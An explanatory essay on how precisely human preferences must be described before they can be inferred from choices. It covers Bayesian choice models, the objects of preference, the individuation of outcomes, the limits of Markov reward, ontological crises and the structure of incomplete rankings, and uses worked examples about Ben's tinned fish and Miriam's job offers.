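# Describing human preferences precisely enough to infer them from choices

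## What a description of preferences must contain

To have a preference is to rank one thing above, below or level with another. Preference inference means working out what someone prefers from evidence, chiefly her choices. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and psychologists study how ordinary people infer them. *Learning Structured Preferences*, by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, reviews research finding that 18-month-old children already know that other people's tastes can differ from their own, and can work out those tastes after watching several choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence would like machines to infer preferences too, so that the machines can serve people who have never written down what they want.

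Anyone who tries to infer preferences from choices must first know what they are looking for. They need a description of preferences, which is a statement of what a person prefers, or of the kinds of preferences people have, that is exact enough to derive consequences from.

In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a tin of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe, having misread the label, that the tin contains it. He makes the same movement either way. He may also have taken the tin because it was the cheapest or the nearest. More generally, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas note in *From Weights to Words* (2026) that options typically differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them leaves it unclear which difference mattered.

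In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. This removes the difficulty, since Ben prefers the anchovies by definition, but it also means nobody can say that he picked the wrong tin, which is what Ben himself will say when he opens it. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and the view that preferences are mental rankings now appears to dominate in both economics and psychology.

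### Regimentation

Most everyday words for what people want are too loose to infer anything from. Even "Ben wants a tin of tuna" has two readings. He may want a particular tin, such as the one he set aside yesterday, or he may want a tin of tuna, no matter which. The two readings lead to different predictions about what he will do if he is offered an identical tin.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called the remedy regimentation, which means recasting a theory in a logically clear and rigorous language, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*. Quine chose first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A description of preferences can use a formal language or a restricted part of English, as long as each sentence has one fixed meaning.

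Quine thought that a clear substitute for a vague expression only had to serve the purposes that made the original useful. He called the substitute's other features "don't-cares". His model case was the ordered pair in mathematics. Mathematicians need only that (a, b) equals (x, y) exactly when a = x and b = y, and more than one definition in terms of sets meets this condition. The definitions differ on what a pair is, but Quine thought the difference harmless. By the same standard, "prefers" need not have a uniquely correct definition, and a proposed definition can be judged by whether it supports the inferences people want to draw.

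The claim "she values honesty" is hard to test because a defender can reconcile it with nearly anything she does. Calling a friend's bad first novel promising counts against the claim if it concerns her own speech, but hardly at all if it concerns how she would like public officials to behave. The claim also doesn't specify how much kindness she would give up for how much candour, or whether she cares about honesty for itself or for the trust it brings. A month of observation could refute a more precise version: "When a friend asks for her opinion, she prefers giving an unwelcome true answer to giving a welcome false one, and gives the true one at least nine times in ten."

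The exact statement also leaves out much of what people mean by valuing honesty, and some of what it leaves out may matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. It describes this assumption as part of the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Even someone who agrees with the paper needs to replace the loose statement with an exact one before inference can begin.

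### The parts of a description

An exact description has five matters to settle, and Ben's tin raises all of them.

A description of preferences must name the objects of preference, the things that Ben ranks. These might be tins, suppers or whole evenings. Economists usually work with bundles of goods, while most philosophers take the objects to be propositions, such as "Ben eats tuna tonight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the choice of objects matters with an example in which someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A ranking of the goods alone would seem to change with every new project, even though her ranking of the results might have stayed the same.

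A description of preferences must also specify the form of the ranking. Logicians usually start from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽, and define the others from it. Ben strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not; he is indifferent if both hold. A utility function assigns numbers to the objects, with higher numbers for preferred objects. If only the order matters, 1 for tuna and 0 for anchovies describes Ben exactly as well as 50 and 3. The two descriptions differ only in a theory that also gives meaning to the gaps between the numbers.

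A ranking, with or without numbers, leaves out why Ben ranks things as he does, and this is the matter of internal structure. de Font-Reaulx has a second character, Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She has an instrumental preference for being vaccinated, which is to say that she wants it for what it leads to, and what it leads to is not having the flu. A utility function can give high numbers to both outcomes but has no place for the "because" that connects them. The omission matters for prediction. Suppose Miriam learns that she is already immune. If vaccination simply had a high number of its own, she should still want the injection; if she wanted it only as protection, she should lose interest. (Structure of another sort appears where goods work together, as a bicycle frame and its wheels do.)

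A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, which consists of a state and an action, and the theory assumes that the agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time. Inverse reinforcement learning methods recover a reward function from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx objects that researchers commonly treat reward and utility as the same thing. On his account, the reward function should represent only what Miriam finds good in itself, and her utilities should follow from it together with her beliefs about what leads to what. Researchers using a method that confuses the two may infer from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

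A description must also specify the conditions under which a preference counts. At the shelf, Ben prefers the tin in his hand to the one beside it, but he would reverse that preference if he read the label properly. A person's informed preference is what she would prefer with true and relevant beliefs, and a description has to make clear whether it reports informed or actual preferences. With tinned fish, it seems obvious which preference should count. It is less obvious for de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A helpful machine must either supply him with cigarettes or not.

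Finally, the description needs a choice model, the assumed rule by which preferences, beliefs and planning produce choices. Owain Evans's *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that choices depend on a person's beliefs and plans as well as her preferences, so inaccurate beliefs or inefficient plans generally make the preferences harder to infer. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, a grant summary for a project Evans led at Oxford, gives route planning as an example. People often plan worse routes than Google Maps does because they cannot compare as many paths. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that they preferred those routes.

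A toy description of Ben's preferences might read as follows. Ben ranks suppers, and he wants tins only for the suppers they make. He ranks a tuna supper one unit above an anchovy supper. The ranking that counts is the one he would have if he knew what was in each tin. He usually takes the tin he believes will make the better supper, and he misreads one pair of labels in ten. Observing Ben could refute most of this description, but not the sentence about which ranking counts, because that sentence records a decision about what the description is for.

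### One person's preferences and the kinds people can have

The toy description covers only Ben, but an inference method must start with a description of the kinds of preferences that he, or anybody, might have. This set of candidates is called the hypothesis space. The method can only shift probability among these candidates, so if they all rank tins by flavour and Ben buys by price, no amount of shopping data will enable it to identify his preferences.

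Choosing the space of candidates therefore commits one to a view of human psychology, sometimes a strong one. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *Social cognition*, a candidate is any assignment of utilities to fruits, and the utilities are independent, so learning that someone likes pineapples reveals nothing about whether she likes grapefruit. This is a simplifying assumption, as the chapter says, but it also rules out learning about a general taste for sour things. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman use a richer space of possible agents in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Each candidate combines a utility function with a set of beliefs, a way of discounting the future and a level of noise, so one hypothesis can be that someone wants tuna but misread the label.

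A useful space of candidate preferences has to be wide enough to include the person's own and narrow enough for her choices to rule some candidates out. In 2015, the computer scientist Can Eren Sezener proposed searching over all programs that could generate a person's rewards, which leaves out almost nothing. The equation for this search is incomputable, and Kaj Sotala, in *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015), judged the proposal too general to test accurately.

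### Inference with Bayes' rule

Given a hypothesis space and a choice model, the inference itself is short. Let u be a candidate utility function and C the choices that an observer has seen. Bergen and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(u | C) ∝ P(C | u) · P(u)

Here P(u), the prior, is the probability of the candidate before any choice is observed, and P(C | u), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with those utilities would choose as Ben did. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To make the probabilities add up to 1, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for each candidate and divide each product by the sum of these products.

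The choice model supplies the likelihood. A common one is the Luce rule, which computer scientists call softmax:

P(c | u) ∝ exp(β · u(c))

Options with higher utility get higher probability, and β sets how sharply probability rises with utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. Bergen and colleagues read β as a measure of how close she comes to perfect rationality. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) uses a rule of the same form, but includes the randomness to account for factors the observer has not modelled. The same value of β can therefore reflect either the person's carelessness or gaps in the observer's knowledge.

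Suppose Ben is offered a tin of anchovies and a tin of tuna, and he takes the anchovies. The numbers in this example are invented. Ben either prefers anchovies, with utility 1 for anchovies and 0 for tuna, or prefers tuna, with the utilities reversed. Three shoppers in ten prefer anchovies, and β is 2. A shopper who prefers anchovies then takes the anchovies with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and one who prefers tuna takes the anchovies with probability of about 0.12.

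| Candidate | Prior | Probability of taking anchovies | Product | Probability after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben prefers anchovies | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.264 | 0.76 |
| Ben prefers tuna | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.24 |

One choice has raised the observer's probability from 30% to 76%. The size of this increase depends heavily on β. At β = 0 the probability would have stayed at 30%, and at β = 15 the odds in favour of anchovies would have been about 1.4 million to one.

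The calculation so far assumes that Ben reads the labels correctly. Suppose instead that, whatever his tastes, he has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking each tin for the other. A tuna lover then takes the anchovies with probability 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.20, and the observer ends with a 64% probability that Ben prefers anchovies, instead of 76%. If she has heard him complain about anchovies and starts at 2%, his choice raises that probability to only 8%, while her probability that he misread the labels rises from 10% to 42%. These figures illustrate de Font-Reaulx's point about the example, that what one already knows about Ben's tastes is evidence about whether he made a mistake.

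The products in the table add up to about 0.35, the probability that a shopper of unknown tastes takes the anchovies. Jern and colleagues show why this total matters. If someone takes a bag with candy X and three other candies over a bag with a single candy, nearly anyone would have done the same, so the choice is almost no evidence about how much they like X. If they take a single piece of X over a bag with one piece each of four other candies, the choice is good evidence that they like X a lot, because hardly anyone would otherwise give up four candies for one. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X, and the model's predictions agreed with their rankings. This is evidence about how people judge one another's preferences, but the experiment did not test whether those judgments are correct, because the people making the choices were hypothetical.

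### Where the question was posed

The question took shape in AI alignment in 2015. In the first chapter of his thesis, Evans adopts a technical definition of preference suited to inference from choices, asks what class of objects preferences should range over, and separates actual from informed preferences and basic from derived ones. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) was worried about superintelligent machines and asked how to build one that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. He warned that intention may itself be hard to define cleanly in formal terms. He also compared the task to training a program to recognise cats, except that a value learner would have to classify outcomes instead of images, and he asked what an outcome is and what format the training data would take.

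Sotala took up Soares's question that November. Daniel Dewey had earlier proposed that a machine keep a pool of possible utility functions and act on their weighted average, but Sotala objected that this offered no criterion by which anyone, including the machine, could judge whether a utility function was correct. Sotala therefore listed eight criteria that a model of one person's values should meet. It should be useful for AI safety engineering, psychologically realistic and specific enough to test. It should explain how values drive behaviour and fit existing theories in neighbouring fields. It should also allow for inner conflict, for values that change, and for the extension of old values to new situations, as when the invention of the aeroplane raised the question in American law of how far up a landowner's property goes. None of the eight addresses what values range over, a question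 that Evans and Soares had both raised.

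## The things that preferences rank

An observer could describe Ben as ranking tins, suppers or entire courses his life might take. The description can express his preferences only if it distinguishes between options whenever he cares about the difference. Ben will look inconsistent when he isn't if the objects are too coarse. But if they are too fine, no two of his choices will concern the same things, so one choice won't help predict another.

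### Goods, acts, propositions and histories

Economists' bundles of goods are lists of quantities, such as two tins of tuna and one loaf. Shops record bundles, and trade-offs between goods are easy to state, such as how many loaves Ben would give up for a third tin. But bundles leave out what he wants the goods for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have tried to add this with household production functions, which specify the results a household can get from the goods it buys, but these functions are very difficult to determine. They are also a second unknown alongside preferences. If Ben stops buying flour, he may have lost his taste for bread, or his oven may have broken.

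In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished what people do from what they get. A state of the world settles the facts a person is unsure of, a consequence is what happens to her, and an act is a mapping from states to consequences. For example, taking an unlabelled tin is the act that leads to a tuna supper if the tin contains tuna and an anchovy supper if it doesn't. Savage required that the states leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to an Italian restaurant. If she cares about tiramisu, her description must include whether the restaurant serves it.

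Some choices that look inconsistent make sense once we separate acts from consequences. The economist Amartya Sen described a person who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. If she is ranking "tea", "cocaine" and "staying home", then adding an option she doesn't want has reversed her ranking of the other two. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply that she may not be ranking the options as they are offered. She ranks tea in a house she presumes to be free of cocaine above staying home, and staying home above tea in a house where people take cocaine. She learns from the second invitation that her acquaintance's house is the second kind, so she stays home.

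Savage's theory requires preferences over every mapping from states to consequences, including bizarre ones. For example, one mapping gives Ben a tuna supper in every state, even states where no tuna is left in the sea. Ben will never face that option, so we can't infer from his choices where he ranks it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by using only one kind of object. Acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the desirability of a proposition A is:

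Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · Des(A ∧ Sᵢ)

Exactly one of the propositions S₁, S₂ and so on is true. P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A, and A ∧ Sᵢ means that both hold. The desirability of A is therefore an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. Suppose Ben is 90% sure that the left-hand tin contains tuna, and a tuna supper has desirability 1 and an anchovy supper 0. "Ben takes the left-hand tin" then has desirability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

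Propositions can express preferences about things that nobody chooses, such as Saturday's weather or a friend's recovery. They also separate the two readings of "Ben wants a tin of tuna", since "Ben gets the tin he set aside" and "Ben gets some tin of tuna" are different propositions. But a proposition's desirability depends on beliefs as well as tastes. When Ben reads the label, the desirability of taking the left-hand tin changes, though he likes tuna as much as before. Desirability also measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which is not always a guide to what to do. Miriam would be sorry to learn that she will be on antibiotics next week, because it would mean that she had an infection, but it doesn't follow that she should refuse them.

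If we keep adding detail to a proposition, we end up with a complete history of the world, which settles every question Ben could care about. Histories can therefore express nearly any preference about what happens. But nobody has compared two of them in full, and there are far too many to compare one by one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified kind of history, a sequence of observations and actions. Even with only ten combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps. An observer sees Ben live through one of them, so any usable description has to build the ranking of histories out of something smaller.

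A history of what Ben observes also leaves out some of what happens in the world. If a friend betrays him and he never finds out, he may observe exactly what he would have if the friend had stayed loyal. Most people would not call those two lives equally good. Bowling and colleagues partly address this by also considering preferences that belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does.

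### Sen's apple and the individuation of outcomes

Anyone who uses objects coarser than complete histories must decide when two outcomes count as the same. Philosophers call this individuation, and another of Sen's examples, from 1993, shows why it matters. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (y) or take nothing (x), and she politely takes nothing. Had there been a second apple (z), she would have taken one. If C(S) stands for what she chooses from the options in S, then:

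C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}

No ranking of x, y and z fits both choices. The first implies that having nothing is better than having the apple, and the second implies that having the apple is at least as good as having nothing.

The usual remedy is to redescribe the outcomes so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" count as different things to do at a dinner table. Both of the guest's choices can then fit a single ranking, from best to worst: taking an apple and leaving one, taking nothing, taking the last apple.

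Bossert and Suzumura propose an alternative that leaves the outcomes unchanged. They add a norm, which is a list of the options that the guest may not take from a given menu, and require only that her choice be at least as good as every option the norm permits. She can then prefer the apple to nothing on both occasions. Both accounts fit her choices, but they differ on her preferences. Under the first, she would rather go without than take the last apple. Under the second, she would like the apple but is holding back. A host who wanted to please her would need to know which account was right.

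Redescription worries the philosopher John Broome because it is too easy. Mamou retells his example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. We can therefore split "staying home" in two, according to what he turned down, and the circle becomes a line:

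home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering refused)

Broome asked where this would end. We could label every outcome with the alternatives that the person rejected. No outcome would then appear in two different choices, and nobody could ever violate transitivity in practice, however erratic their behaviour. An axiom that rules nothing out is useless for inference as well, since an observer who allows herself any redescription can explain every choice Ben has made and predict none of the ones he will make. (Norms are no safer. If she may write the norm after seeing the choices, she can forbid whatever he didn't take.)

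Broome's answer was to restrict redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness is a plausible reason to care which apple one takes, so the guest's outcomes count as different. In Mamou's application of the principle, Maurice's two ways of staying home are the same outcome, so his preferences really are circular. Broome also offered an alternative that keeps such outcomes distinct but requires people to be indifferent between them.

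Both versions of the restriction presuppose a view of what it is rational to care about, and Broome meant this as a problem for followers of David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes the moderate Humean as someone who believes that no single preference is irrational, though some combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that she can't accept either version, because each implies that some individual preferences are irrational, but that without a restriction her consistency requirements rule nothing out.

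The philosopher James Dreier thought Broome's principle too strict. He proposed asking Maurice whether he would prefer mountaineering or turning down Rome to stay home, though Maurice could never face that choice. On Dreier's view, Maurice's circle is rational if he prefers turning down Rome to stay home. Mamou objects with a second character, Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would give the answer Dreier requires, yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the person, and so cannot show whether that description is legitimate.

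For preference inference, Broome's principle has a more practical defect. If Ben avoids tins with blue labels for no reason, the principle treats the blue tin and the red tin as the same outcome, and an observer who follows it will keep predicting his choices wrongly. She needs to know what Ben cares about, whether or not it is rational. A suggestion by Philip Pettit, which Mamou also discusses, is more useful to her. Pettit argued that people are moved by the properties of outcomes, such as being polite or being cowardly. The same property can appear in many choices, so an observer can test whether it explains a person's behaviour. For example, if the guest leaves the last apple because taking it would be greedy, she should also leave the last biscuit. A redescription that applies to only one choice can't be tested this way.

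### Rewards for single steps

Reward functions apply to single steps, which are much smaller objects than histories. Most reward functions in AI are Markov, meaning the reward for a step depends only on that step. Markov rewards are popular largely because they make computation easier. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, but a Markov reward lets an agent plan by solving many small problems and combining the solutions.

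Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied how this convenience limits the tasks a reward function can express. They imagined that Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, who maximises reward, by choosing a Markov reward function. They considered three kinds of task. Two concern policies, which are rules that assign an action to every state. Alice might divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, or rank them from better to worse, possibly leaving some uncompared. In the third kind, she ranks trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, she might prefer trajectories on which Bob arrives safely at a goal in under thirty steps, or at least reaches an intermediate goal in under twenty. For each kind, Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

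One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Ben's meals have the same form if he chooses tuna or anchovies at lunch and again at supper, and wants one of each in either order. Let the rewards be L₁ for tuna and L₂ for anchovies at lunch, and S₁ and S₂ for the same at supper. The two days he likes are worth L₁ + S₂ and L₂ + S₁, and the two he dislikes are worth L₁ + S₁ and L₂ + S₂. The two days in each pair add up to L₁ + L₂ + S₁ + S₂, so no choice of rewards can make both good days worth more than both bad ones. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it only rescales the numbers for supper.

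A reward similarly cannot express a task as simple as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The agent may go north, south, east or west as long as it never changes direction, but the reward for a single step cannot depend on the direction of the previous one. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly all the conditions they tried, there were some sets that a reward could not express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

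They also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either constructs a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. A reward function inferred from Ben's behaviour at home may therefore fail at his office, although his preferences are the same in both places.

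The main reply came from Bowling and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 paper. They began with preferences over histories and asked when a Markov reward can represent them. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Together these hold exactly when utility has the form:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for the first step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. In this formula, the first step can shrink or erase the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. Ben's lunch does reverse the order, since he prefers anchovies for supper if he had tuna for lunch, and tuna if he had anchovies.

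Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work by Abel's group solved the two-state example by enlarging the state. If the state at supper includes what Ben had for lunch, a reward can go to a supper that differs from lunch. At the extreme, the state includes the whole history. The four standard axioms are then enough, because the reward for a step can be the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. However, an agent would need complete memory to compute such a reward. Enlarging the state also redescribes the outcomes, since "tuna after a tuna lunch" is a redescribed outcome just as "the last apple" is in Sen's example. If the state includes the whole history, no state occurs twice, so Broome's worry applies again.

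Abel and colleagues also gave a different sort of counterexample, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, because the agent's experiences are the same under both. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. This seems reasonable for a robot's task but less so for a person. Someone may want to be the kind of person who would return a lost wallet, even if she never finds one. Her preference is about what she would do, which even a complete history of events leaves out unless we add facts about what would have happened.

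Other researchers give up the single number. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that rewards with several dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In Ben's case, one reward could count tuna meals and another anchovy meals, and an acceptable day would need at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power requires violating at least one of their axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the stronger claim that bodily drives such as hunger are thresholds to meet and that no single maximised reward can represent them. That seems too strong. If someone wants to keep their blood sugar within safe limits for as much time as possible, a reward of 1 for every step within those limits represents the threshold well enough.

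We can also keep the single number and attach it to histories. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office must complete several sub-tasks in a fixed order, and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it completes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formalisms of this kind for preferences that extend over time.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. On this view, policies are the objects of preference, and the results about Markov reward show the limits of one notation for ranking them. De Font-Reaulx, in objecting to confusing reward with utility, took reward to represent what a person finds good in itself. Two reward functions could then rank policies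 identically but differ in whether they represent Miriam as valuing being vaccinated or only being well. A description of preferences has to make clear which meaning of reward it uses.

### Concepts that may not fit the world

Whatever objects we take preferences to rank, we have to describe them in some set of concepts, normally those of the person whose preferences we are describing. These concepts may not match how the world is divided up. For example, when aeroplanes began to fly over private land, landowners found that their concept of property did not fit the new situation.

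de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examined the problem for machines. An ontology, in this sense, is an agent's model of what the world contains. Suppose that an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and that it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its physics with quantum mechanics, the new model may not refer to atoms at all, and the old goal no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One could avoid it by defining goals over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but he rejects this because the people who build the agent care about the room and not about its thermometer readings.

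He proposes translating the new model's states into the old one's with a map φ, and giving each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. Where the match is unclear, φ can assign probabilities to several old states. He chooses φ and a second map in the other direction so that each model predicts as well as possible what happens in the other, including what the agent would see.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. The best map from ten runs sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope.

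The ends are the easy case, because the agent can tell when it has reached one. If its goal had been the third place from the left, the same map would give full value to the fourth of the five places and about half to the third. It's far from obvious that the agent, or anyone who had set it that goal, would agree with this result. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also points out that humans go through ontological crises, and suggests finding out how they resolve them.

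Nobody knows how to map some human concepts onto physical systems. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed starting from the partial comparisons that people make in their own mental models and generalising them until they cover all possible universes. Wei Dai, who has written widely on such problems, objected that he couldn't see how to do this even for one of his own preferences. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he has no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Dai considered this a very hard philosophical problem and did not think standard machine learning could solve it.

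Armstrong replied that the difficulty is part of symbol grounding, the problem of connecting the symbols in someone's mind with the things in the world they stand for. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. His reply moves the problem to a different part of the project but doesn't make it easier. To find out what Ben means by "tuna", an observer can show him some fish. But if she asks him what counts as "a good experience" for an insect or a computer program, he may have no answer, and his concept may not determine one. Dai suggested studying how people extend such concepts when they do philosophy, in the hope of programming or teaching a machine to do the same.

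## The form of the ranking: completeness, consistency and priority

An observer who assumes that Ben's ranking of suppers has no gaps or circles can predict many of his choices from a few, but she will misdescribe him if it has either. The usual assumptions are the four axioms about lotteries in the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and A ~ B means that the person is indifferent between A and B.

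| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The person can compare any two options. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Her comparisons form a line. |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0 | Mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides changes nothing. |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1 | Some gamble on the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one. |

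Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, Σ p(x) · u(x).

Ben's suppers show how the proof works. Suppose he likes tuna best, then sardines, then anchovies. By continuity, some gamble between tuna and anchovies is as good to him as sardines. If that gamble has a 60% chance of tuna, we can set u(tuna) = 1, u(sardines) = 0.6 and u(anchovies) = 0. By independence, we can replace sardines with this gamble inside any lottery. An even chance of sardines or anchovies then becomes a 30% chance of tuna and a 70% chance of anchovies. Every lottery over the three fish reduces in this way to a gamble between tuna and anchovies. The chance of tuna in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and Ben prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

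The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function a · u + b represents Ben equally well if a is positive, so tuna, sardines and anchovies could instead be 50, 31.2 and 3. But the number for sardines must always be 60% of the way from the number for anchovies to the number for tuna. The theorem therefore gives meaning to the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers, though it doesn't show that Ben calculates anything, or that he cares about supper more than Miriam does.

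Without lotteries, choices reveal only the order in which someone ranks the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, gave a learning program 30 comparisons generated from a hidden utility function. The function it learned implied the same preferences but had a slightly different shape, and they point out that no number of such comparisons would recover the original.

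Transitivity saves an observer the most work. A hundred suppers make 4,950 pairs, but if the ranking is complete and transitive, fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons put them all in order. Independence lets her predict Ben's choices among gambles from his utilities for suppers. But suppose he chooses a guaranteed tuna supper over an 80% chance of lobster, and a 20% chance of lobster over a 25% chance of tuna. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of no supper mixed into both options, so no utilities fit both choices. Benavoli and colleagues agree with critics that independence is too strong an assumption about people. Their learner therefore assigns a value to each act as a whole, without separating the person's beliefs from her tastes. It can fit Ben's choices, but it can't use his utility for lobster to predict his choices among new gambles.

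### Gaps in the ranking

Miriam has two job offers, one managing a hospital and one managing an orchestra, and both pay £40,000. She can't say which is better. She may be indifferent between them, or she may have no ranking of the two.

Philosophers try to separate these cases with the small-improvement argument. Suppose the hospital raises its offer to £40,500, which Miriam clearly prefers to its first offer. If she had been indifferent between the first offer and the orchestra, she should now prefer the hospital, because transitivity implies that if A ≻ B and B ~ C, then A ≻ C. But she is still undecided, so she was not indifferent and her ranking has a gap.

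A sceptic can reply that Miriam is just bad at telling close options apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who dislikes sugar clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This person's apparent indifference isn't transitive, although their tastes are simple. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold σ, so that a person picks an option only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than σ.

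We can test the sceptic's explanation by raising the hospital's offer again, to £41,000. Miriam notices each rise, so on the threshold model each adds more than σ to the job's utility. The first offer was at most σ below the orchestra, so after two rises the hospital job must be more than σ above the orchestra, and she should take the hospital job. If she is still undecided, the threshold model can't explain her indecision.

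A set of utility functions can represent such gaps. Miriam prefers x to y only if every function in the set ranks x higher. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, credits the economist Robert Aumann with showing that sets of expected utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries. In Miriam's case two functions are enough, one that gives more weight to her career in medicine and one that gives more weight to music.

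| Offer | Medical function | Musical function |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, £40,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Hospital, £40,500 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Orchestra, £40,000 | 4 | 7 |

Both functions rank the hospital's second offer above its first, but they rank the orchestra differently. An observer with this description can predict that Miriam won't take the lower hospital salary when the higher one is available, but not which job she will take.

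The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that reflection or information would fill in exactly one way, those that could be filled in several ways, and those that nothing would fill. Its example of the third kind is someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If Miriam's gap is of the first kind, an observer can wait for her to think it over, but if it is of the second, her later decision won't show what she preferred all along.

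### How each comparison narrows the set

Aryal describes geometrically what an observer learns from a comparison. A utility function over a finite list of options assigns a number to each option, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per option. Learning that a ≽ b eliminates every function with u(a) < u(b), which removes half the space. Further comparisons remove more, and the remaining functions form a cone with flat sides.

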